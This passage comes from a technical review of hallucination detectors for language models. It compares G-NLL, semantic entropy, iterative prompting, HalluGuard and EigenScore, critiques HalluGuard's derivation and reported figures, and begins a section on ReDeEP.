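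Aichberger and colleagues approximate the most likely answer by generating one at temperature zero, then add up the negative log-probabilities of its tokens. They call this sum G-NLL. It matches the average token probability detector, except that it isn't divided by the length of the answer. The earlier example of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 has a G-NLL of 2.63. Adding twenty more tokens at 0.9 raises it to 4.74 but lowers the average negative log-probability. The derivation therefore determines which answer to score and whether to divide by length, both of which the heuristic leaves open. Farquhar and colleagues divide by length in their calculations, but acknowledge that this has little theoretical justification.

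Aichberger and colleagues compared G-NLL with five entropy scores, each based on ten samples, on trivia questions, search queries and school mathematics problems. They used six models from the Llama 3.1 and Falcon Mamba families, and tuned the sampling temperature for the entropy scores on separate questions. G-NLL had an average AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.707 for discrete semantic entropy, the best of the entropy scores. G-NLL did best in 10 of 12 settings with short answers but only 3 of 6 with full sentences.

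This pattern makes sense because G-NLL has the flaw that semantic entropy was meant to fix: it gives "Paris" the same score whether the other likely answer is "Rome" or "It's Paris". The flaw matters less for short answers, which leave less room for rewording than sentences do. The labels may also have helped G-NLL, because word overlap tends to mark long answers as incorrect and G-NLL tends to be higher for long answers. On short answers, G-NLL's average lead over the best entropy score was 0.013 with labels based on word overlap and 0.005 with labels from a language model.

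The results also vary much more between studies than between methods. On full sentences, discrete semantic entropy averaged about 0.61 in these experiments, while semantic entropy averaged about 0.79 in the original ones, which used different models and some different datasets. A lead of 0.014 in one study therefore doesn't reliably predict which method will do better elsewhere.

Aichberger and colleagues prefer the zero-one rule partly because its score is easier to estimate. They prove that, when sampling from the model itself, one can be confident of estimating the log-probability of the most likely answer to within $\epsilon$ after

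$$N \geq \frac{1}{P_\epsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

samples, where $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of failure and $P_\epsilon$ is the combined probability of all answers whose log-probability is within $\epsilon$ of the highest. If $P_\epsilon$ is 0.3 and $\delta$ is 0.05, ten samples are enough. Their corresponding bound for the entropy over strings is

$$N \geq \frac{(b-a)^2}{2\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{2}{\delta}$$

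where $b-a$ is the range of possible log-probabilities. With a range of 20 and $\epsilon$ at 0.5, it asks for nearly 3,000 samples. But both formulas give numbers that are sufficient, not necessary, so they do not prove that entropy really needs 300 times as many. In simulations with a vocabulary of 20 tokens and answers of four tokens, where they could calculate both quantities exactly, a single temperature-zero answer usually gave an accurate estimate of the highest log-probability, while estimates of entropy still varied substantially with several samples.

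A better argument for the zero-one rule is that it matches the detector's task. Suppose ten answers to one question fall into groups of six and four, and ten answers to another fall into groups of seven, one, one and one. Entropy ranks the second question as riskier, at 0.94 compared with 0.67. But if each group's share is its chance of being right, the most common answer has a 40% chance of being wrong for the first question and only a 30% chance for the second. A detector that has to judge one answer should therefore rank the first question as riskier, as the zero-one rule does. Applied to groups of meanings, the zero-one rule gives the share of answers outside the largest group, which is the simple score missing from the original comparison. Aichberger and colleagues derive a version of this score but leave testing it to future work.

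Scoring-rule theory therefore supports a score that takes a lot of computation, one that takes almost no extra computation, and probably others, so the success of any one of them is little evidence for the theory. An earlier paper from the same group, *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024), said that Kuhn and colleagues had introduced semantic entropy "without proper theoretical grounding" and supplied a derivation. The derivation clarified what the score measures, but the score had already been in use for more than a year. For G-NLL, the theory made an existing heuristic more precise. It also predicted that better approximations of the most likely answer would detect errors better, which could have turned out to be false. The prediction held on TriviaQA, where temperature-zero answers worked much better than random samples, and a wider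 search for the most likely answer worked slightly better still.

### Ignorance or several right answers?

Semantic entropy and G-NLL both give higher uncertainty scores when a model has several plausible answers, even if the question has several right ones. In *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) try to separate this legitimate variety from variety caused by a lack of knowledge. Their method, iterative prompting, puts a possible answer into the prompt and measures how much the model's next answer changes. They expect a wrong suggestion to change the answer less when the model has learned the subject well.

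Two models that each answer A half the time and B half the time both have a semantic entropy of 0.69. They can still differ in how they respond when their first answer is added to the prompt. One might again choose A or B with equal probability, while the other always repeats its first answer. The mutual information between the first and second answers, which measures how much one reveals about the other, is 0 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. If repeated answers from the true distribution would be independent, mutual information is a lower bound on how far the model's pairs of answers depart from the true pairs, so a high value proves that the model's distribution is wrong. A low value doesn't show that the distribution is right, because a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer whatever the prompt suggests also has low mutual information.

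The assumption about how models respond to suggestions is the weak point, because a model that has learned the right answers may still repeat whatever is in its prompt. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) calls the assumption unrealistic, citing research on what models do when a prompt contradicts what they have learned.

### What ambiguity does to the theory

Tomov and colleagues give a formal account of when entropy should work. They compare the model's distribution over meanings, $p$, with a true distribution, $p^*$, and split the model's total uncertainty into two parts:

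$$-\sum_c p^*(c)\log p(c) = H(p^*) + KL(p^* \,\|\, p)$$

The first part, aleatoric uncertainty, is the entropy of the true distribution. It is zero when a question has only one right answer, such as which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack (insulin), and above zero when several answers are reasonable, such as which medication to take for type 2 diabetes. The second part, epistemic uncertainty, measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one.

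If a question has one right answer, epistemic uncertainty is $-\log$ of the probability that the model gives to that answer. Tomov and colleagues prove that high entropy implies high epistemic uncertainty in this case. For example, if no answer has a probability above 0.5, the right one doesn't either, so epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.69.

Their theorem for low entropy is weaker. An entropy below about 0.33 means that some answer has a probability of at least 0.9. If that answer is wrong, epistemic uncertainty is at least 2.3, so the model's average epistemic uncertainty limits how often such confident errors can happen. If the average is 0.3 and 70% of questions have low entropy, confident errors can make up at most 19% of the low-entropy questions. If the average is 1.5 instead, the limit is 93%, which is nearly useless.

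These theorems provide part of the link between uncertainty and error that the definition of semantic entropy lacked. But the second theorem has to assume that the model is good on average, so it cannot rule out a model full of misconceptions.

With several right answers, the first theorem no longer holds, so high entropy is not guaranteed to be a bad sign. A model might spread its answers widely because the truth is varied, and have no epistemic uncertainty. Tomov and colleagues add that no score calculated from $p$ alone can distinguish this case from one where epistemic uncertainty is high. The true distribution might be identical to $p$, or it might put all its probability on the answer that is least likely under $p$. With $K$ possible answers, $p$ gives that answer a probability of at most $1/K$, so epistemic uncertainty would be at least $\log K$. This argument also covers much of the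 unambiguous case, since a model that gives one answer a probability of 0.9 may be right or badly wrong.

### The measured drop

To test this, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known answer distributions. For two existing collections, MAQA and AmbigQA, they counted how often Wikipedia supports each correct answer. For a question asking for one component of the "fire triangle", they counted 31 mentions of heat, 32 of fuel and 25 of oxygen, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. They then compared pairs of questions and measured how often each score ranked the one with higher epistemic uncertainty first. Random ranking would give 0.5, as with AUROC. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, each before and after training to follow instructions. The table averages the results over all six.

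| Score | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Probability of the most likely answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Linear probe | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

All five scores fell sharply, though the linear probe fell less because it started lower. Iterative prompting, the method designed for questions with several answers, did no better than semantic entropy. The score based on disagreement among models fell furthest, from the best on TriviaQA to chance on MAQA. The theory explains how this can happen. If three models each put all their probability on a different right answer, they disagree as much as possible, yet the average of their predictions may exactly match the true distribution of answers.

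Many of the scores ranked the most ambiguous questions backwards, with high entropy accompanying low epistemic uncertainty. The original theory's rule that higher entropy means higher epistemic uncertainty is therefore correct only when there is little ambiguity, and a user may not know how ambiguous a question is.

The problem was worse with larger models. On MAQA, semantic entropy scored 0.69 for the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and 0.52 for the 27-billion-parameter version, while on TriviaQA its score rose from 0.78 to 0.93. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models give varied answers mostly because they lack the relevant knowledge, while larger ones more accurately reproduce the real variety of correct answers. If so, high entropy on questions like MAQA's will become a less reliable sign of missing knowledge as models improve.

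### Does the drop apply to hallucination?

The drop was similar for Gemma 3 12B when Tomov and colleagues counted in either of two large web and text collections instead of Wikipedia. A more serious objection than the choice of text is that the experiment did not measure hallucination. A model that always answers "oxygen" to the question about the fire triangle is right every time, but by this measure its epistemic uncertainty is about 2.2, because it never mentions heat or fuel. Semantic entropy gives it a score of zero, which is correct for a hallucination detector but counts as a mistake in this experiment. Such cases are common in the data because the models trained to follow instructions gave nearly the same answer every time to most questions.

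The TriviaQA column is also a poor test of semantic entropy against the probability of the most likely answer, because the target is epistemic uncertainty. Tomov and colleagues calculated that target from the model's distribution over groups of meanings, which semantic entropy also uses, whereas the probability of the most likely answer is based on one string. The lower figure for that probability therefore does not contradict the results for G-NLL, which concern whether answers are right.

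Ambiguity can still cause false alarms in a hallucination detector. If a model asked to name a princess in the film *Frozen* answers Elsa two-thirds of the time and Anna the rest, it is never wrong, but its semantic entropy is about 0.63. A perfectly informed model would score 1.1 on the fire triangle, more than the 0.80 for the groups of seven, two and one. The experiment does not show how much these false alarms would lower an ordinary AUROC.

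Users can avoid some of them by asking a more precise question or by asking for all the right answers at once, although the theorems do not cover the second approach. Neither approach helps when the subject itself has several right answers, as with treatments for type 2 diabetes. For those cases, Tomov and colleagues recommend training models to represent their own uncertainty, for example by learning to predict several answers to the same question jointly, instead of trying to extract uncertainty from models that were never trained to represent it.

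## Does a proved risk bound yield a better detector?

Semantic entropy and G-NLL both start from a definition of uncertainty. HalluGuard starts from an inequality that is meant to limit how wrong an answer can be. Zeng and colleagues presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. In their slides, Zeng and colleagues describe it as a move from "heuristic scoring to interpretable risk decomposition". The score has three terms:

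$$\det(\mathcal{K}) + \log \sigma_{\max} - \log \kappa^2$$

Here $\mathcal{K}$ is a table of similarities based on the neural tangent kernel, $\kappa$ measures how lopsided that table is, and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the most that one step of writing can magnify a small disturbance. (Another detector called HalluGuard, a small language model fine-tuned to check claims against documents, is unrelated.)

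### The neural tangent kernel

A neural network's output depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For any input $x$, one can calculate how fast the output $f(x)$ would change if each weight rose slightly. The list of these rates, with one entry per weight, is the gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x)$. The neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018, multiplies the gradients for two inputs entry by entry and adds up the results:

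$$k(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x')$$

The kernel measures how much a small training step on one input would change the output for another. For example, the model $f(x) = ax + b$ has two weights, $a$ and $b$. Its gradient with respect to those weights is $(x, 1)$, so the kernel between inputs $x$ and $x'$ is $xx' + 1$. The kernel between 1 and 2 is 3, and the kernel between 2 and itself is 5. A training step on input 2 that raises its output by 0.05 therefore raises the output at 1 by 0.03.

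The Gram matrix lists the kernel for every pair in a set of inputs. For the inputs 1 and 2 it is

$$\mathcal{K} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its determinant is $2 \times 5 - 3 \times 3 = 1$. For the inputs 1 and 1.1, which the network treats almost alike, the determinant is only 0.01. The determinant is also the product of the matrix's eigenvalues, which measure how spread out the gradients are in different directions. The condition number $\kappa$ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest.

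Theorists like this kernel because it hardly changes during training in an extremely wide network with suitable starting weights. Training then behaves like regression with fixed features, and mathematicians can prove a lot about that kind of regression. Real language models have finite width and learn new features as they train, so those results hold for them only approximately. Zeng and colleagues reduce the effect of this mismatch by assuming smooth behaviour only for the average meaning of the model's answers, and only under small disturbances.

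### Splitting the risk in two

Suppose an encoder turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Write $u^*$ for the correct answer, $u_h$ for the answer the model gave, and $\bar u$ for the average of all the answers it might have given. Zeng and colleagues define the risk as the distance between $u^*$ and $u_h$, and split it with the triangle inequality:

$$\|u^* - u_h\| \leq \|u^* - \bar u\| + \|u_h - \bar u\|$$

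They call the first distance on the right data-driven hallucination, caused by flawed knowledge, and the second reasoning-driven hallucination, caused by instability while the model generates text.

The inequality is true, since it holds for any three points, but it does not justify the names "data-driven" and "reasoning-driven". It separates errors in the model's average answer from departures from that average. If a model makes the same multiplication mistake every time, its average answer is wrong and the whole error counts as data-driven, even though faulty reasoning caused it. Much of the error counts as reasoning-driven when a model has only partly learned a birthday and gives a different date each time, although the cause is missing knowledge.

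One of the paper's examples has a similar problem. John saves $3 a day for four weeks and buys a $12 toy, so he has $72 left. The model converts four weeks to 40 days, multiplies by $3 to get $120, subtracts $12 and answers $108. According to the paper, the reasoning-driven part of the risk grows through the later steps until it dominates. But those steps are correct arithmetic applied to the wrong number of days. They aren't unstable, so a detector that attributed the error to their instability would have misdiagnosed it.

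### The data-driven term

The bound on the data-driven part is

$$\|u^* - \bar u\| \leq (1 + a + b)\, \inf_{u \in U_h} \|u^* - u\|$$

The last factor is the distance from the correct answer to the nearest point in $U_h$, the set of meanings the model can represent. The factor before it increases that distance and contains $a$ and $b$. The quantity $a$ accounts for imperfect pre-training and depends on the number of parameters and the prompt length, while $b$ accounts for a mismatch between the model's training data and the task.

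This step relies on Céa's lemma, a 1964 result that the Galerkin method, a procedure for solving equations approximately, finds a solution almost as good as the best one available. Zeng and colleagues make the very strong assumption that the model's average answer is a solution of this kind. If the model can represent the correct answer exactly, the last factor in the bound is zero, which implies that the average answer is exactly right. A model with a learned misconception is a counterexample, because it can represent the truth and still give the same false answer every time. The assumption therefore excludes the errors that sampling-based detectors already miss.

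The paper also uses $U_h$ in more than one way. In some places it is the space that contains the encoder's output for any answer, including the correct one, so the data-driven term is zero for every model. In the derivation of the score, $U_h$ is a smaller space built from a limited number of disturbances, which avoids this problem.

### The reasoning-driven term

For the other part, the bound is

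$$\|u_h - \bar u\| \leq n\,e^{-n\epsilon^2/C}\,\alpha\left(e^{\beta T} - 1\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of sampled answers, $T$ is the number of tokens, $\beta$ is the rate at which disturbances grow, $\epsilon$ is an error tolerance, and $\alpha$ and $C$ are constants.

The factor $e^{\beta T}$ reflects the sensible idea that small disturbances can compound. If each token magnifies an earlier disturbance by 5%, it grows to 2.7 times its original size after 20 tokens and about 130 times after 100.

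The factor $n\,e^{-n\epsilon^2/C}$ is a mistake. It comes from Bernstein's inequality, which limits the probability that the average of many samples is far from the true average. The proof multiplies the size of one answer's deviation by that probability. If $\epsilon^2/C$ is 0.5, the factor is 0.067 for ten samples and 0.0009 for twenty, so ten more samples make the bound about 74 times smaller. But the answer being judged was already written, so extra samples cannot bring it closer to the average.

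The bound is therefore not proved as written. One could probably prove a weaker version that drops the factor with $n$ and keeps the idea of compounding errors. This version would still contain constants that Zeng and colleagues do not measure for any of their models, so nobody could calculate it for an actual answer.

### From the bound to the score

Since the terms of the bound cannot be calculated, the detector uses three proxies, each with a theorem of its own.

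The determinant stands in for the data-driven term. The slides of Zeng and colleagues say that it "captures factual fidelity", and the main text bounds the approximation error by a constant times a negative power of $\det(\mathcal{K})$. A larger determinant would then mean a lower limit on the error. However, the argument begins with a lemma that points the other way:

$$\inf_{u \in U_h} \|u^* - u\| \leq R_s\,\lambda_{r+1}^{s}$$

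Here the eigenvalues are in decreasing order, $\det(\mathcal{K})$ is the product of the first $r$, and $R_s$ and $s$ are positive constants. The next eigenvalue, $\lambda_{r+1}$, is therefore no larger than the geometric mean of the first $r$, which is $\det(\mathcal{K})^{1/r}$. The lemma then gives an upper bound proportional to $\det(\mathcal{K})^{s/r}$, a positive power. One version of the appendix gets a negative power by using a lower bound on an eigenvalue where the argument needs an upper bound. Another version states the theorem with a positive power, which contradicts the main text.

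The sign of the exponent determines whether the limit on the error rises or falls as the determinant shrinks. For example, when the determinant falls from 1 to 0.01, the limit becomes ten times as large with an exponent of −1/2 and a tenth as large with an exponent of 1/2.

The theorem for $\sigma_{\max}$ is standard and correct. If no step magnifies a disturbance by more than $\sigma_{\max}$, then $T$ steps magnify it by at most $\sigma_{\max}^T$. The theorem for the condition number $\kappa$ bounds the variance of the output by a constant times $\kappa^2$, so a higher $\kappa$ allows more instability. The table compares the signs these theorems imply with the signs in the score.

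| Term | Effect of a higher value on the bound | Sign needed in a risk score | Sign in HalluGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\det(\mathcal{K})$, negative power | Lower | − | + |
| $\det(\mathcal{K})$, positive power | Higher | + | + |
| $\log \sigma_{\max}$ | Higher | + | + |
| $\log \kappa^2$ | Higher | + | − |

No reading gives every term the right sign. With the positive power, HalluGuard is a risk score, but the condition number has the wrong sign. With the negative power, it could be treated as a reliability score, where higher is better, but then $\sigma_{\max}$ has the wrong sign. So the derivation fails the earlier test of whether a theory fixes the formula, including the sign.

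The score also leaves out answer length, although the bound grows exponentially with it. If $\sigma_{\max}$ is 1.05, the factor $e^{\beta T} - 1$ is about 79 times as large for a 100-token answer as for a 20-token one, but the two answers get the same score if their kernels are the same.

The theory also doesn't explain why the terms should be added. Zeng and colleagues suggest that $\log\det(\mathcal{K})$ can replace $\det(\mathcal{K})$ because each rises when the other does. This replacement keeps answers in the same order if the determinant is the only term, but it can change the order when other terms are added. Suppose one answer has a determinant of 0.9 and other terms that add up to 0, while another has a determinant of 0.1 and other terms that add up to 1. Their totals are 0.9 and 1.1 with the determinant, but about −0.1 and −1.3 with its logarithm, so the order reverses.

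The paper also allows the weights to be fitted to each task. It recommends standardizing each term by its mean and standard deviation on a validation set, so a term that varies little in that set will count for more in the final score than its formula suggests.

### What the detector computes

A true neural tangent kernel for Llama-2-70B requires a gradient with about 70 billion entries for each output number. HalluGuard instead samples ten answers at temperature 0.5 and builds its Gram matrix from their features. Zeng and colleagues argue that natural variation between samples can substitute for small disturbances of the input. They report that, once the answers have been generated, clipping the features and computing the score takes less than a millisecond per question. That speed is plausible for a ten-by-ten matrix of similarities but not for gradients over billions of weights.

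Any set of features has a Gram matrix, but that matrix is a neural tangent kernel only if the features are gradients. Results about training dynamics therefore do not automatically apply to a matrix of similarities between answers. Zeng and colleagues also train projection layers in the implementation, which makes it differ further from the kernel in the theorems.

The score does make sense as a measure of disagreement between samples. Suppose two answers have feature vectors of length 1 and a similarity of $c$. The determinant is then $1 - c^2$, and the condition number $\kappa$ is $(1+c)/(1-c)$. If the answers are nearly identical ($c = 0.99$), the determinant is 0.02 and $\log \kappa^2$ is 10.6, so the score without $\sigma_{\max}$ is about −10.6. If they are very different ($c = 0.1$), the values are 0.99 and 0.4, and the score is about 0.6.

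Both terms thus raise the score when answers differ, as a heuristic detector based on agreement would. The minus sign before $\log \kappa^2$ contradicts the variance theorem but is correct for measuring disagreement. By contrast, the main text's bound on approximation error implies that near-identical answers are the riskiest, because their determinant is close to zero. If HalluGuard works, the idea behind sample agreement explains why better than the bound does.

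### EigenScore, an earlier determinant

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, had already used a determinant to measure disagreement. Their detector also samples ten answers at temperature 0.5. It takes the hidden state of each answer's last token at the model's middle layer, and builds a matrix $\Sigma$ whose entries measure how similar each pair of hidden states is. The score, called EigenScore, is

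$$\frac{1}{n}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\lambda_i$$

where $n$ is the number of answers and the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma + \alpha I$. The constant $\alpha$, set to 0.001, stops the determinant from reaching zero. If all ten answers have nearly the same hidden state, nine of the eigenvalues are close to 0.001, and each adds about −6.9 to the sum. Varied answers have larger eigenvalues and so a higher score.

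EigenScore has a derivation too. The entropy of a multivariate Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, is half the log-determinant of its covariance matrix plus a constant. Chen and colleagues therefore interpret EigenScore as the entropy of the answers' meanings. The derivation is short, its assumption is clear, and the score correctly rises as the answers spread out. Like semantic entropy, EigenScore also relies on the premise that models vary their answers when they are wrong.

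The Gaussian assumption is doubtful. A model that answers "Paris" half the time and "Rome" the other half produces two clusters of hidden states, not one bell-shaped cloud. Ten answers are also far too few to measure spread in 4,096 dimensions. In addition, the paper's formula subtracts the average of each hidden state's own numbers, but the covariance in the entropy formula requires subtracting the average hidden state across answers. As a result, one eigenvalue stays large even if all ten answers are identical.

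Chen and colleagues add a step called feature clipping, for which they give no derivation. They store the hidden states of 3,000 recent tokens and truncate values in the highest and lowest 0.2%, hoping to make the model less likely to repeat a confident error. With LLaMA-7B on the conversational questions in CoQA, clipping raised EigenScore's AUROC from 0.793 to 0.804, and that of plain word overlap between samples by slightly more, from 0.748 to 0.766.

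In INSIDE's main comparison on CoQA, EigenScore scored 0.804, well ahead of word overlap without clipping and of average token probability, which scored 0.641. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words, average token probability beat EigenScore for all three models, though only by 0.836 to 0.827 for LLaMA-7B. In PARALLAX, a more tightly controlled comparison, the INSIDE method did about as well as chance.

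HalluGuard uses the same number of samples, temperature, layer and token position as INSIDE, along with the same constant of 0.001, store of 3,000 tokens and 0.2% clipping. Their sampling settings differ only in how many unlikely tokens the software may choose from. If HalluGuard used the logarithm of the determinant and the same features, its first term would be ten times INSIDE's EigenScore.

INSIDE is theory-based by any definition that includes HalluGuard, and its score follows more closely from its derivation than HalluGuard's does. Zeng and colleagues nevertheless group INSIDE with "empirical uncertainty diagnostics" and present HalluGuard as the detector with a theory. Any result in which HalluGuard outperforms INSIDE is therefore a comparison between two theory-based detectors.

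### How well does HalluGuard do?

Zeng and colleagues compared HalluGuard with 11 other detectors on ten benchmarks, using nine models ranging from GPT-2 (117 million parameters) to Llama-2-70B. Four benchmarks test answers that depend on facts or a source, three test multi-step reasoning, and three test responses to instructions or misleading questions. The other detectors include average token probability, semantic entropy, P(True), SelfCheckGPT and INSIDE. The researchers labeled each answer either by its word overlap with a reference answer or by using a language model as a judge.

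The table gives AUROCs on RAGTruth, a benchmark of answers based on supplied documents. RAGTruth mixes several kinds of task, so a detector may score higher by recognising the task. The figures for SAPLMA, the supervised probe described earlier, come from a comparison in the appendix.

| Model | HalluGuard (overlap) | INSIDE (overlap) | SAPLMA | HalluGuard (judge) | INSIDE (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
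| GPT-2 | 0.755 | 0.734 | 0.728 | 0.624 | 0.620 |
| OPT-6.7b | 0.801 | 0.795 | 0.789 | 0.710 | 0.661 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.823 | 0.753 | 0.794 | 0.649 | 0.646 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.846 | 0.777 | 0.810 | 0.718 | 0.661 |

HalluGuard did best in every row, but the size of its AUROC lead over INSIDE depends on the labels. For Mistral-7B, the lead is 0.070 with word-overlap labels and 0.003 with a model judge. For OPT-6.7b, it is 0.006 with word-overlap labels and 0.049 with the judge. Averaged over the four models, switching from word-overlap labels to the judge reduces the lead from about 0.04 to about 0.03. The switch also lowers HalluGuard's own AUROC by 0.09 to 0.17, much more than the difference between the two detectors.

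Chen and colleagues' experiments show similar sensitivity. With LLaMA-7B on CoQA, EigenScore's AUROC rose from 0.764 to 0.835 when they raised the word overlap required for a correct answer from 0.3 to 0.7.

At least one simple baseline did better than a more sophisticated one. On RAGTruth with QwQ-32B and word-overlap labels, average token probability had an AUROC of 0.739, compared with 0.665 for semantic entropy. HalluGuard had a substantial lead over average token probability, about 0.11 with either set of labels. If these figures are right, HalluGuard's formula is better than that heuristic on this benchmark, whatever the merits of its derivation.

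SAPLMA is harder to beat, though it was not one of the 11 main baselines. It outperformed INSIDE on two of the four models in the table. HalluGuard's lead over SAPLMA averaged 0.027 across 15 combinations of five models and three benchmarks (RAGTruth, GSM8K school mathematics, and HaluEval).

### Where errors compound

If instability during reasoning is a distinct source of error, HalluGuard should have its largest advantage on problems with many steps. On GSM8K with word-overlap labels, its lead over INSIDE was 0.013 for Llama-2-7B, 0.015 for Llama-3-8B and 0.050 for Llama-2-70B. Word overlap is a poor way to label mathematics answers, because a solution can share nearly all its words with the reference and still have the wrong number. With labels from a model judge, the leads rose to 0.037, 0.076 and 0.060.

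The clearest support comes from the Snowballing benchmark, where early mistakes lead to later ones. HalluGuard had an AUROC of 0.926 for OPT-6.7b, 0.933 for Llama-2-7B and 0.980 for Llama-2-70B, compared with 0.782, 0.817 and 0.890 for INSIDE. These gaps are among the largest in the paper, and they occur where the theory predicts them.

These results do not show that the theory explains them correctly, because snowballing problems differ from document-based questions in length, format and typical mistakes as well as in how errors grow. It would be more informative to use one dataset, insert the same mistake at different points in solutions of fixed length, and check whether the instability terms rise with the number of steps that depend on the mistake.

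Zeng and colleagues also used detectors to guide a model while it was writing. They used beam search, which keeps several partial answers and continues the most promising ones, in this case those with the best detector scores. On MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, HalluGuard raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 72.7% to 81.0%. Energy, a simple score computed from the model's raw outputs before they become probabilities, raised it to 78.0%. On an instruction-following benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.2% without a detector, 68.6% with the energy score and 71.0% with HalluGuard. HalluGuard did best both times, but the energy score achieved most of the same improvement.

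### What do the ablations isolate?

One ablation removes the condition number. On MATH-500, the correlation between HalluGuard's estimates and a reference trend fell from 0.985 to 0.890, and the mean squared error rose from 0.019 to 0.038. The term therefore helps to reproduce the trend, but these metrics don't measure how much it improves the ranking of individual answers. That would require comparing the detector's AUROC with and without the term.

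In a more revealing ablation, Zeng and colleagues replaced HalluGuard's usual features with vectors from three separate text encoders (BERT, SimCSE and E5). Across 15 combinations of five models and three benchmarks, the average AUROC fell by 0.040 with BERT and by 0.023 with E5. On RAGTruth with QwQ-32B, the E5 version still scored 0.827, compared with 0.810 for SAPLMA and 0.777 for INSIDE.

The detector kept most of its advantage when a Gram matrix of E5 vectors replaced its usual features. That matrix has nothing to do with the gradients of QwQ-32B, so the theorems about that model's neural tangent kernel cannot apply to it. The kernel therefore does not seem to be essential, at least for the determinant and the condition number. Zeng and colleagues instead conclude that their usual features capture the structure of the model's reasoning, which external encoders cannot fully preserve.

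None of these experiments is the substitution test described earlier, which would keep HalluGuard's answers, projection layers and normalisation but replace its three terms with something simpler, such as the average distance between answers. The comparison with INSIDE is close to that test because many settings match. But HalluGuard also has extra terms, trained layers and normalisation on validation data, and any of these could account for its lead.

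### Testing the bound

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the bound tracks the growth of risk as reasoning gets longer. They took a realistic distribution of reasoning lengths from the Snowballing data. They created "empirical" risks by computing the theory's own data-driven and reasoning-driven terms and adding a small amount of random noise. They found that the resulting curve had nearly the same shape as the theoretical one and concluded that the bound correctly describes how errors propagate.

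The points had to fall near the curve because they were made by adding a little noise to it. A theory that predicted smaller errors at greater lengths would have passed the same test if the data had been generated from its own terms. Mayo calls this kind of result "bad evidence, no test". Testing the bound would require measuring how far real answers are from correct ones at different lengths.

The paper uses the same kind of analysis to describe a shift from mostly data-driven errors to mostly reasoning-driven errors at about 15 steps. An exponentially growing term eventually overtakes a roughly constant one, but the crossover point depends on the constants in the two terms. The shift at 15 steps is therefore evidence about language models only if someone has measured those constants.

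In another check, Zeng and colleagues used a real model, GPT-2-small. They calculated how much each step magnifies a small change, using GSM8K prompts and up to 18 steps. This magnification and the instability part of the score, $\log \sigma_{\max} - \log \kappa^2$, rose together almost perfectly, which is useful evidence that the proxy can track sensitivity in a small model. But $\sigma_{\max}$ is by definition the maximum of the quantity they compared it with, so some agreement was likely. Sensitivity also differs from error, since a model can be very sensitive to its prompt and still get the answer right.

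### Does HalluGuard transfer?

HalluGuard did well on several kinds of benchmark, and Zeng and colleagues conclude in their slides that its signals "transfer across task families". The experiments show that one formula can work on many tasks, but by that standard average token probability also transfers to every benchmark where it beats chance.

To test whether HalluGuard transfers between datasets, researchers would have to use the same projection layers, normalisation means and standard deviations, threshold and any fitted weights on both. Changing the normalisation alone could affect the results. Suppose the condition number varies widely between trivia answers but very little between mathematical solutions. The condition-number term would hardly affect the ranking of mathematical solutions if it kept the scale from trivia, but it could decide that ranking if it were rescaled. Results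 on separate benchmarks therefore do not support the claim that the theory makes HalluGuard generalise better than heuristics.

### Inconsistencies in the reported figures

Some of HalluGuard's published numbers conflict. Two tables in the same version of the appendix report the share of hallucinations it catches on RAGTruth when 5% of correct answers are wrongly flagged. For GPT-2, one gives 51.4% and the other 61.4%. For Mistral-7B, they give 59.2% and 69.2%. SAPLMA catches 55.1% for GPT-2 and 60.5% for Mistral-7B, so for each model, which detector is better depends on the table.

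In another version of the appendix, HalluGuard's results on TruthfulQA in one table match its results on HaluEval in another to two decimal places, on three measures for each of five models. This is most likely a labelling mistake, since the text describing the TruthfulQA table refers to HaluEval. Similarly, the main text discusses results for MATH-500, but the corresponding table rows are labelled BBH, a different reasoning benchmark.

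The paper also reports results on POPE, which tests whether models report objects that are not in a picture. But the six models the paper lists, including GPT-2, accept only text. Running POPE on them would require adding an image component or describing the pictures in words, and a test based on descriptions would measure something different.

These inconsistencies make small differences hard to trust, though they do not show that HalluGuard's advantage is false. The proceedings entry for Zeng and colleagues gives an address for their code. Anyone who reruns the experiments could save the ten answers to each question and compute HalluGuard, EigenScore and the average distance between answers from the same features. If HalluGuard still performed best on datasets not used in its normalisation or training, the advantage would be due to its formula. Crediting the theory would also require repairing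 the derivation and showing that it leads to that formula.

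## Do detectors built on the model's inner workings transfer better?

Some detectors start from a theory about which parts of a language model produce hallucinations. Researchers can test such a theory more directly than HalluGuard's bound, by altering those parts and seeing how the answers change. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a theory for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model. It defines a hallucination as an answer that contradicts the documents or is not supported by them, even though the documents are accurate and relevant.

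### How ReDeEP works

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads and a feed-forward network, and both add numbers to the hidden state. Each attention head gives every earlier token a weight and brings in information mostly from the tokens with the highest weights. A feed-forward network works on one token at a time, and research suggests that these networks store much of what a model learns in training.

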